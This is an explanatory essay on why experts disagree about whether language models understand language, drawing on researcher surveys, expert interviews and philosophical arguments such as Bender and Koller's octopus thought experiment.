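# Why experts still disagree about whether language models understand

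## The dispute and four possible reasons for it

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions, write essays and computer code, and hold conversations in fluent prose. Researchers disagree about whether these systems understand any of the language they take in and produce. A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers found them split about evenly. Both sides have largely read the same papers and can use the same systems, so ignorance of the facts is not an obvious explanation for the disagreement. Whether models understand also matters in practice, because people may trust a medical or legal system more if they think it understands its subject.

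Whether a model understands is a different question from whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it feels like to be that model. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, reports that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. But researchers can study what a model grasps of a sentence without settling that, and Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, thinks they will make progress only if they keep the two questions separate.

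### What a language model is

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In Trott's example, a model of English should give "salt and pepper" a higher probability than "salt and computer". Early language models counted how often one word followed another and struggled to produce a grammatical sentence. Today's models use a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

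Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how a language model works. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then adjusts each list based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first encode aspects of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training it does this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the network further on examples of following instructions and on people's ratings of its answers.

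Nobody writes dictionary definitions or facts about the world into the network by hand. It acquires any it has because they helped with prediction or with the later training. Both sides accept this. Sceptics, who deny that language models understand (either in principle or for the systems that exist), stress how simple the prediction task seems, since it concerns only which words follow which. Proponents, who hold that language models do or could understand in some non-trivial sense, reply that a simple task can require a complicated mechanism. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, in which the simple requirements of survival and reproduction gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison shows that sceptics can't safely infer a simple mechanism from a simple task, but it leaves open which mechanism a language model has.

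### The two sides and their three questions

Later reviews still rely on the survey of the debate in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), written by two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and published in the journal PNAS in 2023. Mitchell and Krakauer write that AI researchers had generally agreed that machines did not understand their data as people do. Face-recognition software, for example, could pick out a face with no notion that faces are parts of bodies. Large language models ended that agreement shortly before the paper was written.

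Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sides with those who say language models understand. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he answers the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" by arguing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". By adding "in any falsifiable sense", he leaves it to those who deny understanding to name a test that the statistics would fail. Proponents therefore rely on models' performance as evidence. By 2022, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, often equalled or beat people on the standard tests of language understanding.

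The linguist Emily Bender holds the opposite view. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller argued that a system with access only to the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They illustrated this with an octopus that eavesdrops on an underwater cable. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly without ever having felt a tickle. On this view, understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation rather than to other words. Sceptics attribute the widespread belief that models understand to the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding them.

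Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to three questions:

- Is talk of understanding a category error here, one that mistakes associations between words for associations between words and experience?
- Do the models, even without physical experience, form something like the concepts that people have, and does making them larger improve those concepts?
- If they form no such concepts, can their vast systems of correlations do the same work anyway?

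A concept, in this sense, is an internal model of a category, situation or event that includes some information about what causes what. It lets a person generalise to new cases and work out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

Answering these questions takes different kinds of work. If talk of models understanding is a category error, no experiment is needed to settle the matter. Whether models have concepts depends on what goes on inside them, which researchers can investigate. The question about correlations could remain in dispute even if a model did everything that a person with concepts can do, because the parties might still disagree about what to call it. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense then to call the model's solutions "shortcuts". They judged that the systems of the time showed only limited signs of the abilities that concepts give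 people, but they allowed that there could be new, nonhuman kinds of understanding.

In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), Krakauer answered the title question "Yes and no". He granted that language models have understanding in the sense of coordination, as when one person asks for the spoon and another passes it. He thought they probably lacked a more demanding, constructive kind, such as a student shows by learning calculus and applying it to a problem the teacher never mentioned.

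### What has changed since the map

Mitchell and Krakauer wrote about systems such as GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, which took in text and produced text. Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on logic problems. Many models now also process images and audio. Many also run as agents, meaning that a surrounding program lets the model search the web or execute code and then gives it the results.

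Some of the earlier examples are out of date. Keller and Eisenmann note that in 2025 language models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest whose problems are new each year. That looks much like applying mathematics to a problem the student had never been told about. A sceptic can answer that Krakauer also spoke of applying the mathematics "in your life", and that contest problems are narrower than that.

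The premise that models encounter only text has also weakened. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file, then cannot open it, and so gets feedback from the world on the word "delete". They caution that this feedback arrives mostly as more text, that it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it, and that nothing physical is at stake for the model. They know of no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

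None of this has brought agreement. Van Duijn and colleagues still describe the field as deeply divided, and people are still asking Mitchell and Krakauer's questions almost in their original form. A January 2026 preprint, for example, is titled *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* The argument over statistics continues too. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) coin the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the idea that models cannot be linguistically competent because, like their crude predecessors, they are statistical models that learn from strings of words. That so much new evidence has brought so little agreement suggests that the parties are divided by more than facts about the models.

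### Four sources of disagreement and their signs

At least four things might explain the dispute. Experts may mean different things by "understand". They may have different priors, meaning views of how probable machine understanding was before they saw a given piece of evidence. They may have different evidential standards, meaning rules for what kind of result counts and how strongly. Or they may expect different things of the models. Each of these should leave a recognisable sign, and a model that explains a joke is a convenient case for looking for all four.

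In April 2022 Google announced that PaLM could explain jokes that were not on the web. Its researchers had written the jokes themselves to make sure of this, according to The Next Web (2022). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Google, later said in an interview that PaLM "could explain why a joke was funny. That shocked me" (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). A proponent and a sceptic could both read one of these explanations and agree that it is correct.

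#### Definitions

Perhaps the proponent uses "understands the joke" to mean that the model can pick out the joke's double meaning, while the sceptic uses it to mean that the model connects the words to experience of the things the joke is about. If so, they may have nothing to argue about. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, discusses William James's classic example, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see this, they have no reason to keep arguing.

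Chalmers turns the point into a procedure in which the parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. In the case of the joke, both may agree that the model identified the double meaning and that it has never had the relevant experiences. But they may still disagree about, say, whether it would notice if someone removed the double meaning, in which case the dispute was only partly verbal.

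The definition of understanding can settle the answer in advance. Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that present systems often meet this condition but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Someone whose definition requires bodily experience will reach a different answer about the same systems.

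#### Priors

A disagreement that comes only from priors should eventually shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proponent began at 50 per cent and the sceptic at 1 per cent, and that both think a model that understands is four times as likely to give a correct explanation as one that does not. After one correct explanation, the proponent should be at 80 per cent and the sceptic at about 4, so the gap grows from 49 percentage points to 76. After five independent results of the same strength, they should be at 99.9 and 91 per cent, and most of the disagreement is gone. A gap that persists after a long run of results therefore suggests that the disagreement has another source, while a gap after one striking demonstration is little evidence of this.

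The one exception is a person whose prior is zero, because no evidence can raise it. Trott calls this kind of position "axiomatic rejection". If a system trained on text by definition cannot understand, then any test it passes must have been a bad test of understanding.

#### Evidential standards

Here the sign is that both sides accept a result but disagree about its weight. Hinton gave a lot of weight to PaLM's explanations of jokes. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said that the ability to see why a joke is funny "had always been a criterion" for real understanding. A sceptic can accept all of these explanations but give them less weight because, as Google's researchers acknowledged, their new jokes shared abstract premises, such as wordplay, with old ones.

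Later experiments give both sides more evidence to consider. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to tell puns from similar sentences without a pun. On a new collection, the models scored around 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed puns and false alarms. Yet small changes often misled them. When the experimenters replaced the ambiguous word "attention" in one pun with "ukulele", which destroys the joke, GPT-4o still found a pun. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, collected 600 jokes of four types, from simple puns to jokes about current events, and found no model that could reliably explain all four. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

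Sceptics treat the ukulele example as decisive evidence against understanding, because they think anyone who had understood the pun would see that it was no longer there, while proponents think it shows that the understanding is patchy. Keller and Eisenmann take the proponents' view when they object to concluding from particular failures that a capacity is entirely absent. Sometimes the dispute is openly about which standards to apply. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) accuses prominent linguists of demanding "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" from models only because their own theories treat these as requirements of language.

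Differences over standards are easy to confuse with differences over definitions. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. "Dr Benchmark" credits the table with the deeper understanding because of its score, while "Dr Decode" credits the formula because of its internal structure. They accept the same facts but weigh them differently because they define understanding differently. If they stopped using the word and asked whether either program could handle a time missing from the table, they should agree. In a dispute over standards, the disagreement would remain even without the word. Both sides would be looking for the same thing, such as the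 ability to tell a pun from a near miss, but would disagree about how strongly one success or failure counts as evidence of it.

#### Predictions

If the disagreement is about what models will do, the two sides should make forecasts that cannot both come true, which they could record and check later. For example, the proponent might predict that within two years no simple change of wording will trick the best models into explaining a pun that isn't there, while the sceptic might predict that testers will still find such changes easily.

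The forecasts on record do not always contradict each other. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast the slogan "Scale is all you need" with an essay in which Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained until "the heat death of the universe". But some who believed in scale allowed that the model might have to learn from more than text. If a model reached human-level intelligence after training on text, images and video, it would confirm their forecast without refuting Browning and LeCun's.

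## What surveys and interviews of researchers show

Public essays and forecasts come from a few well-known people, who may hold firmer views than most of their colleagues. Surveys reach the rest of the field. Two teams have surveyed researchers on questions related to whether models understand, one in 2022 and one in the winter of 2024–25. Interviewers have since asked several prominent researchers to explain their answers at length.

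### An even split in 2022

The evidence that the field is evenly divided comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and described it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents read a statement, marked whether they agreed, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The guessing, an idea borrowed from surveys of philosophers, was meant to show where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views.

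The survey form offered four answers (agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree) and no neutral one, because Michael and colleagues wanted respondents to take a side. Those who could not choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer. The published percentages exclude these people and count weak agreement as agreement. An even split could therefore mean that respondents were firmly divided or that many were near the middle.

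In all, 480 people completed the survey, which is the number Mitchell and Krakauer give when they cite it. But the percentages are based on only the 327 who had published at least two papers in the previous three years in venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. About 6,300 people met that condition, so roughly one in twenty of them took part.

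Three of the statements concerned understanding. Fifty-one per cent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67 per cent when the statement allowed the model to learn from images or from sensors and motors as well. Only 36 per cent agreed that text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands.

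None of these statements is about a system that existed in 2022. A respondent could accept that some future text-only model might understand language while believing that GPT-3 understood nothing. The 51 per cent thought that such a model could understand language, which is a weaker claim than proponents usually make about today's chatbots.

The differences between the three percentages are more informative than the even split. Presumably almost everyone who thought a text-only model could understand thought the same of a model with more kinds of data. If so, about 16 of every 100 respondents objected only to the restriction to text. Another 33 said that even a model with sensors and motors could not understand. Most sceptics therefore kept their answer when Michael and colleagues asked about a model with contact with the world, so the lack of such contact, which the "tickle" example is about,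 can't be their whole case.

At least 15 in 100 respondents must also have believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-based test could show it, a reading Michael and colleagues suggest. These respondents agree with the proponents about what is possible and with many sceptics about what would count as evidence, so a single yes-or-no question would not capture both views.

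#### What respondents took "understand" to mean

Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because they thought any definition would either settle the answer in advance or strike some respondents as plainly wrong. Instead, they told respondents to use the word the way respondents thought the research community should use it. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3 to 5 per cent marked any given question as ill-posed.

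That low figure shows that nearly everyone had a sense of the word in mind that made the question answerable, but they may have had different ones. The 51 to 49 per cent split could in principle come entirely from two groups that define the word differently but believe the same things about the models, and the answers to these three statements don't rule this out.

#### How well the field knew its own mind

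Respondents guessed on average that 49 per cent would agree with the text-only statement, which was almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know the question is controversial and that authors should stop treating either answer as settled.

This guess is less impressive next to the others. Respondents also guessed 47 per cent for the statement about text-only tests, where the true figure was 36 per cent, and for a statement that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, where it was only 17 per cent. When people are unsure what their colleagues think, their guesses tend to average near the middle, and the true figure for the statement about understanding happened to be near the middle too.

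#### Who agreed

Men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand language (58 against 37 per cent), and researchers in the United States were more likely to agree than those in Europe (61 against 31 per cent). Men were also more likely than women to agree with the statement about text-only tests (43 against 21 per cent).

The regional gap affects the headline figure because Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but only 35 per cent of the ACL's members. If the respondents from elsewhere were typical of members from elsewhere, correcting for this would lower agreement from 51 to about 46 per cent. That assumption is doubtful because few people from China, India or Japan took part. The survey also spread largely through Twitter, where 37 per cent of respondents heard about it. Given these limitations, the data support only a rough estimate of about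 half.

Researchers in different regions can read the same conference papers, so the regional gap is hard to explain by different evidence. They may have learned different theories of language, which could affect their priors or their idea of what understanding is. But people's backgrounds predicted their answers less well than their other opinions did. Michael and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Agreeing that a text-only model could understand had a correlation of 0.22 with working in the United States, and 0.42 with believing that recent progress was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (also left undefined, but roughly a machine as capable as people at most tasks). Those who agreed that such a model could understand were also less likely to think that explicit linguistic structure would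 be necessary for solving some important problems (−0.38) or that the field paid too much attention to scale (−0.35).

Michael and colleagues see hints here of "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). If so, a person's wider outlook on the technology partly shapes their answer about understanding, as one would expect if priors mattered. Or people who had concluded that models understand may have become more hopeful about scale as a result. The correlations are modest, and Michael and colleagues warn that individuals don't divide cleanly into the two camps.

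### The same criteria, opposite verdicts

If experts disagreed only because they used a word differently, people with opposite answers should also disagree about what the word requires. The 2022 survey had no question about this. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, but about intelligence rather than understanding.

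Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Respondents were shown a list of criteria that the team had compiled from published definitions of intelligence. They ticked the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence", then the ones that current systems such as ChatGPT lacked, and said whether such systems were intelligent.

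Respondents agreed a good deal on the criteria. Generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations, was chosen by 86 per cent, while 83 per cent chose adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) and the same share chose reasoning. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields in which criteria people chose. Respondents at different career stages differed only on two less popular criteria, having a body and interacting with an environment.

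About 29 per cent of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, and 71 per cent disagreed. The fields differed on this question, with about 86 per cent of computational linguists rejecting the claim, compared with about 55 per cent of cognitive scientists. When respondents were asked to pick out intelligent things from a list, they chose current chatbots less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

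The people who said yes can't all have been using a definition of their own. Even if all of the 14 per cent who did not choose generalisation had called the systems intelligent, 15 of the 29 who said yes must have chosen it. So at least half of the yes camp shared this criterion with most of the no camp, and still disagreed with them. This counts against the idea that the dispute is purely verbal.

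Two people can tick the same box and mean different things by it, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. Højer and colleagues defined reasoning on the form as logical inference, "deductive, abductive etc.". (Abductive inference means inferring the best explanation.) Suppose a model solves a logic puzzle and writes out valid steps. One respondent may think that writing valid steps is enough for logical inference. Another may think the model must have reached its answer through those steps, rather than by recalling a similar puzzle and filling in the steps afterwards. Both would tick "reasoning" and then disagree about whether the model had done any. That dispute would still be verbal, because they mean different things by "logical inference".

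But the second respondent might equally be arguing with someone who also cares how the model got its answer and thinks valid steps are good evidence of that. They would then be disagreeing about what counts as good evidence. The survey data would look the same in both cases. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain their respondents defined the criteria alike.

#### Verdicts without a test

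Højer and colleagues also listed several kinds of test, including the Turing test, IQ tests and standard benchmarks for language models, and asked which of them measure intelligence. Sixty-two per cent of respondents answered that no such test currently exists. Tests of generalisation were the most popular of the listed options, chosen by 37 per cent.

Yet 300 of the 303 respondents judged current systems. Most must have done so without relying on any test they considered adequate, though the form had no "don't know" option. They might have drawn on their own use of chatbots, theoretical arguments or a general attitude to the technology, and prior beliefs could influence any of these more than they could an agreed measurement. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Melanie Mitchell was still discussing how researchers could better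 measure machine cognition.

#### Career stage and research goals

Højer and colleagues report that 77 per cent of senior researchers rejected the claim that current systems are intelligent, while about 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers and 56 per cent of students accepted it. The last two figures need some caution because they may come from a small part of the sample. Since 71 per cent of the whole sample rejected the claim, students and postdocs together can have made up only about a fifth to a quarter of it, unless junior staff were even more sceptical than seniors. The statistical evidence for a career effect is also fairly weak (p = 0.033, meaning that differences this large would turn up about one time in thirty if career stage made no difference). Senior researchers may well be more sceptical, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

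The link with research goals is better supported. The 16.2 per cent of respondents who said they aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call both current and future systems intelligent. Those who study how technology and society interact were more likely to disagree strongly. Wanting to build intelligent machines might make people judge them more generously, or, just as plausibly, people who already think the machines are close to intelligent might choose to work on them. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

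### Why the two surveys do not make a trend

Højer and colleagues included language understanding among their criteria and let respondents define it themselves. Fifty-seven per cent considered it important for intelligence, and 36 per cent said that current systems lacked it. The 36 per cent figure was near the bottom of the range across criteria, compared with 32 per cent for problem solving and goal achievement and 59 per cent for reasoning. Højer and colleagues were surprised that so few respondents thought understanding was missing, given how many studies have argued that models rely on surface patterns. They interpreted the result as a change since 2022, when opinion was evenly split.

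The two results do not show that the share of researchers who deny understanding fell from 49 to 36 per cent in under three years, because leaving the box unticked is not the same as saying that models understand. For example, the form defined embodiment as being situated in a physical environment, which ChatGPT is not, yet 47 per cent of respondents did not tick it as lacking. Some of them perhaps ticked only the gaps they thought important, or only the most obvious ones. The 64 per cent who left understanding unticked must likewise include people who were unsure or passed over it.

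The questions also differ. In 2022 people judged whether some text-only model could ever understand, whereas in 2024 they judged what existing systems lacked, and by then ChatGPT could take in images. In that respect, the 2024 figure of 64 per cent is better compared with the 67 per cent who thought in 2022 that a model with more than text could understand, and the two figures are hardly different. Whether opinion appears to have shifted towards the proponents or not at all therefore depends on which 2022 statement is used.

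The two surveys also had different respondents. Michael and colleagues reported on active authors in language processing, most of them in the United States. Højer and colleagues advertised to neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and others, and many of their respondents worked in north-western Europe. Answers vary by both region and field, so a change in who replied could look like a change of opinion, or hide a real one.

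Opinion may well have changed since 2022. Systems have changed enormously, and even the later survey closed before models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Detecting a shift would require asking the same question twice of similar groups or, better, of the same individuals.

### What interviews add

In September 2026 the science magazine Undark published "What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?", Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts. The interviews are about intelligence in general, but several of the answers depend on the idea of understanding. Antipov (2026) summarises them for Russian readers in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (roughly, "Is AI intelligent at all?").

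Emily Bender, the most sceptical, argued that people who read coherent text automatically assume it expresses someone's thoughts, much as Eliza's users did. She said they supply the meaning of a chatbot's reply from their own knowledge. If that is right, the fluent answers that impress proponents are poor evidence of understanding, because readers would find meaning in them whether or not the model understood.

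Mitchell gave the example of a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT can explain how to fix it and tell the owner to press the red button to the left of the door, but there might be two red buttons. A person would look at the machine, compare it with the instructions and probably work out which button was meant. Mitchell doubts that a system that can write the instructions could necessarily apply them in an unfamiliar kitchen. Mitchell also thinks researchers separate reasoning too readily from acting in the physical world and dealing with other people. For example, someone who can't repair a car can still get it fixed by finding a good mechanic and describing the fault.

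Anima Anandkumar, who has helped build AI systems for weather forecasting, took the opposite side. Anandkumar defined intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings, and said current systems already do both. Anandkumar thought it too narrow to judge them only by their likeness to people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that there is any single ability called intelligence. People have many abilities, and some get in each other's way. For example, the drive to reach a particular result can compete with the urge to explore, which leads a small child to drop things over and over to see what happens.

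Mitchell and Anandkumar would probably both select "adaptability" on Højer and colleagues' form. Anandkumar's example is a program that learns the patterns of the atmosphere from data, while Mitchell's is a person facing a dishwasher that doesn't match the manual. These examples suggest that they disagree at least partly about what adapting is, but a percentage would count them as agreeing about the criterion and disagreeing about the facts. A test could still help them make progress. Researchers could show two red buttons to a model that accepts photographs, and its answer would bear on Mitchell's doubt whatever anyone called the ability.

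Interviews also show that sceptics can give the same answer for unrelated reasons. *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), a conversation with the philosopher Tim Crane, sets out the premises behind his view that AI systems are just computers. Crane holds that only an organism with a point of view can have a mind, and he finds it hard to see how one model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once could have a single point of view. He and Mitchell would presumably both disagree that current systems are intelligent. But repeated successes in unfamiliar kitchens ought to make Mitchell less sceptical, without affecting Crane's premises.

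The wording of a sceptical claim is sometimes compatible with what a proponent believes. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell argues that models may appear to understand language without understanding it "as humans do". The evidence is that they can beat people at advanced mathematics and then fail an elementary school problem, or fail when someone rewords a question. The 2022 statement referred only to understanding "in some non-trivial sense". A researcher could accept both claims, and the survey would then count them as a proponent even if their published essays read like a sceptic's.

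Other people reject the vocabulary. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" is hard to define because people keep repurposing the term, and that grouping so many unrelated technologies under one name is part of the marketing. One of Højer and colleagues' respondents, who regarded the whole notion of intelligence as tainted by eugenics, wrote of the list of criteria, "I chose some, but under duress". The percentages don't distinguish that person's choices from anyone else's.

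Five interviews can't show how common any of these views is, and readers of the interviews disagree about what the experts have in common. Antipov stresses that the five could not agree on what intelligence is. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, a short commentary on the same interviews, Downes (2026) found that most of the experts thought human and machine intelligence were fundamentally different, but complained that none of them explained what makes them different. Bender, for example, says that people attach meaning to words, but not how they do it. Downes suspects that the experts don't know, and thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. If the experts don't know, some of the sceptics' confidence rests on a contrast with human understanding that nobody can yet explain.

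### Questions that would separate the explanations

A survey could combine the reach of the percentages with some of the detail of the interviews. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, priors, evidential standards or predictions, it would have to put questions like these to the same respondents:

- Can any current model pick out both meanings of a pun it has never met? Can any connect the word "tickle" with a sensation? Which of these, if either, do you need before you speak of understanding?
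- How probable is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the best current model understands language in the sense you have just chosen?
- Suppose a model explains 95 of 100 new jokes correctly. How much more likely is that result if the model understands jokes than if it doesn't?
- By the end of next year, will any model also notice when someone has removed the double meaning from a pun, in at least 95 of 100 cases?

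If people split evenly over "understand" but gave nearly the same answers about puns and sensations, their disagreement would mostly be about the word. If they chose the same sense of the word and still gave very different probabilities, similar weights on the jokes would suggest different priors, and different weights would suggest different standards of evidence. Someone who gives 0 per cent could say so, whereas the 2022 form recorded only "disagree". The pun forecasts would show whether the two camps expect different things from the models.

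With a single round, the surveyors still couldn't separate a person's prior from the effect of everything that person had read up to that day. To do that, they could show half of the respondents a new result and ask for their probabilities again, or return to the same people after a year. The survey's length would be a problem. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 86 people gave only partial answers, and many stopped after the background questions, just before they would have had to start saying what they meant by intelligence. Højer and colleagues advise future surveyors to ask fewer questions in more detail.

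## Whether the dispute is about the word "understand"

Michael and colleagues did not define "understand" in their survey, so nobody can tell from the percentages whether the two halves of the field meant the same thing by it. The linguists and philosophers who argue about language models in print usually say what they mean by it, or by the related word "meaning". Comparing their arguments shows what they would still disagree about if they all used the words the same way.

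### The octopus on the cable

Most of the other arguments respond to the one Bender and Koller (2020) make in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which lies outside language and is roughly what a speaker is trying to get across. The meaning relation M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intent i that it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, a guest who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out that the host wants a particular window open in the room they are both in.

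Given these definitions, the argument is that a system trained only to predict text can't learn M. It receives the expressions but never the intents, and the expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out which intents go with them. More text wouldn't help, because it would only supply more expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea,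 great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two claims. The first is a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually produce replies that reveal its lack of understanding. The second is that the octopus understands nothing even while A is satisfied with its replies, because A alone makes sense of them. The second claim follows from their definition of understanding, which the story illustrates but provides no evidence for. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that, for Bender and Koller,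 systems that deal only with form fail to understand "by definition".

Bender and Koller also offer some evidence that children need more than form to learn a language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learn the sounds of a foreign language from a person in the room but not from a recording. This is weaker evidence about machines, which learn by a different method from vastly more text.

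Experiments can test the prediction, and part of it has already failed. A reader's comment under the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that Bender and Koller said no pure language model could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which came out the same year as their paper and was also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers.

No such result can refute the definition. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding, so no score on a translation test could count against them.

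### Replies that start from another view of meaning

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, grant that the octopus couldn't find a coconut but deny that this leaves it without meanings. In their view, Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that the key to meaning is reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. "Justice" has a meaning although there is no object to point at, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, or sell and track them entirely online. People would recognise even stamps they had never imagined, because each would play the same part in a system of payments, letters and deliveries.

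Piantadosi and Hill's whole argument depends on what philosophers call conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning lies largely in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. They argue that people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so the text contains clues to how those concepts relate, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. They say it is an empirical question whether training on text recovers these relations, and that the answer is partly yes. One study they cite found that a model trained only on text had recovered the main structure of the space of colours.

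That study could have found the opposite, which would have weakened Piantadosi and Hill's case. But no experiment could show that to have a meaning is to have the right relations to other concepts. Bender and Koller could accept the colour result and still say that the model had learned which colour words resemble each other without learning what any of them refers to.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) deny that speakers need any contact with the things they talk about. Their example is Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. (Gödel did.) When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anyone. Luke has no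 relevant experience and no substantial true beliefs about Peano. He differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, through a chain of speakers and writers, to Peano himself.

The premise is that a word's history and speakers' deference to experts together determine what the word refers to. Most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches, so they say something false when they call an elm a beech. If history matters in this way, the text that developers feed to a model is more than bare form, because its words come with a history of people using them to refer to things.

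Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have a decisive argument that a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. It is hard to see what experiment would supply one, since a model and the ants might produce exactly the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen also limit their conclusion to whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. They note that Bender and Koller ask a different question, whether a model can learn what its words refer to. A word can refer to something its user barely understands. Luke refers to Peano while understanding next to nothing about him, and the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus could not recognise one.

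Their premise does help against a more abstract version of the sceptical argument. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities in completely different worlds, with no concepts in common. Both have the same number of concepts and one word for each. It is possible, though unlikely, that the probability of every word in every context is the same in both languages. Since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, the two vocabularies might also look identical. A model would then learn exactly the same thing from either community's text, so nothing it learned could determine which set of concepts its words express. Nissani concludes that language models understand nothing they say.

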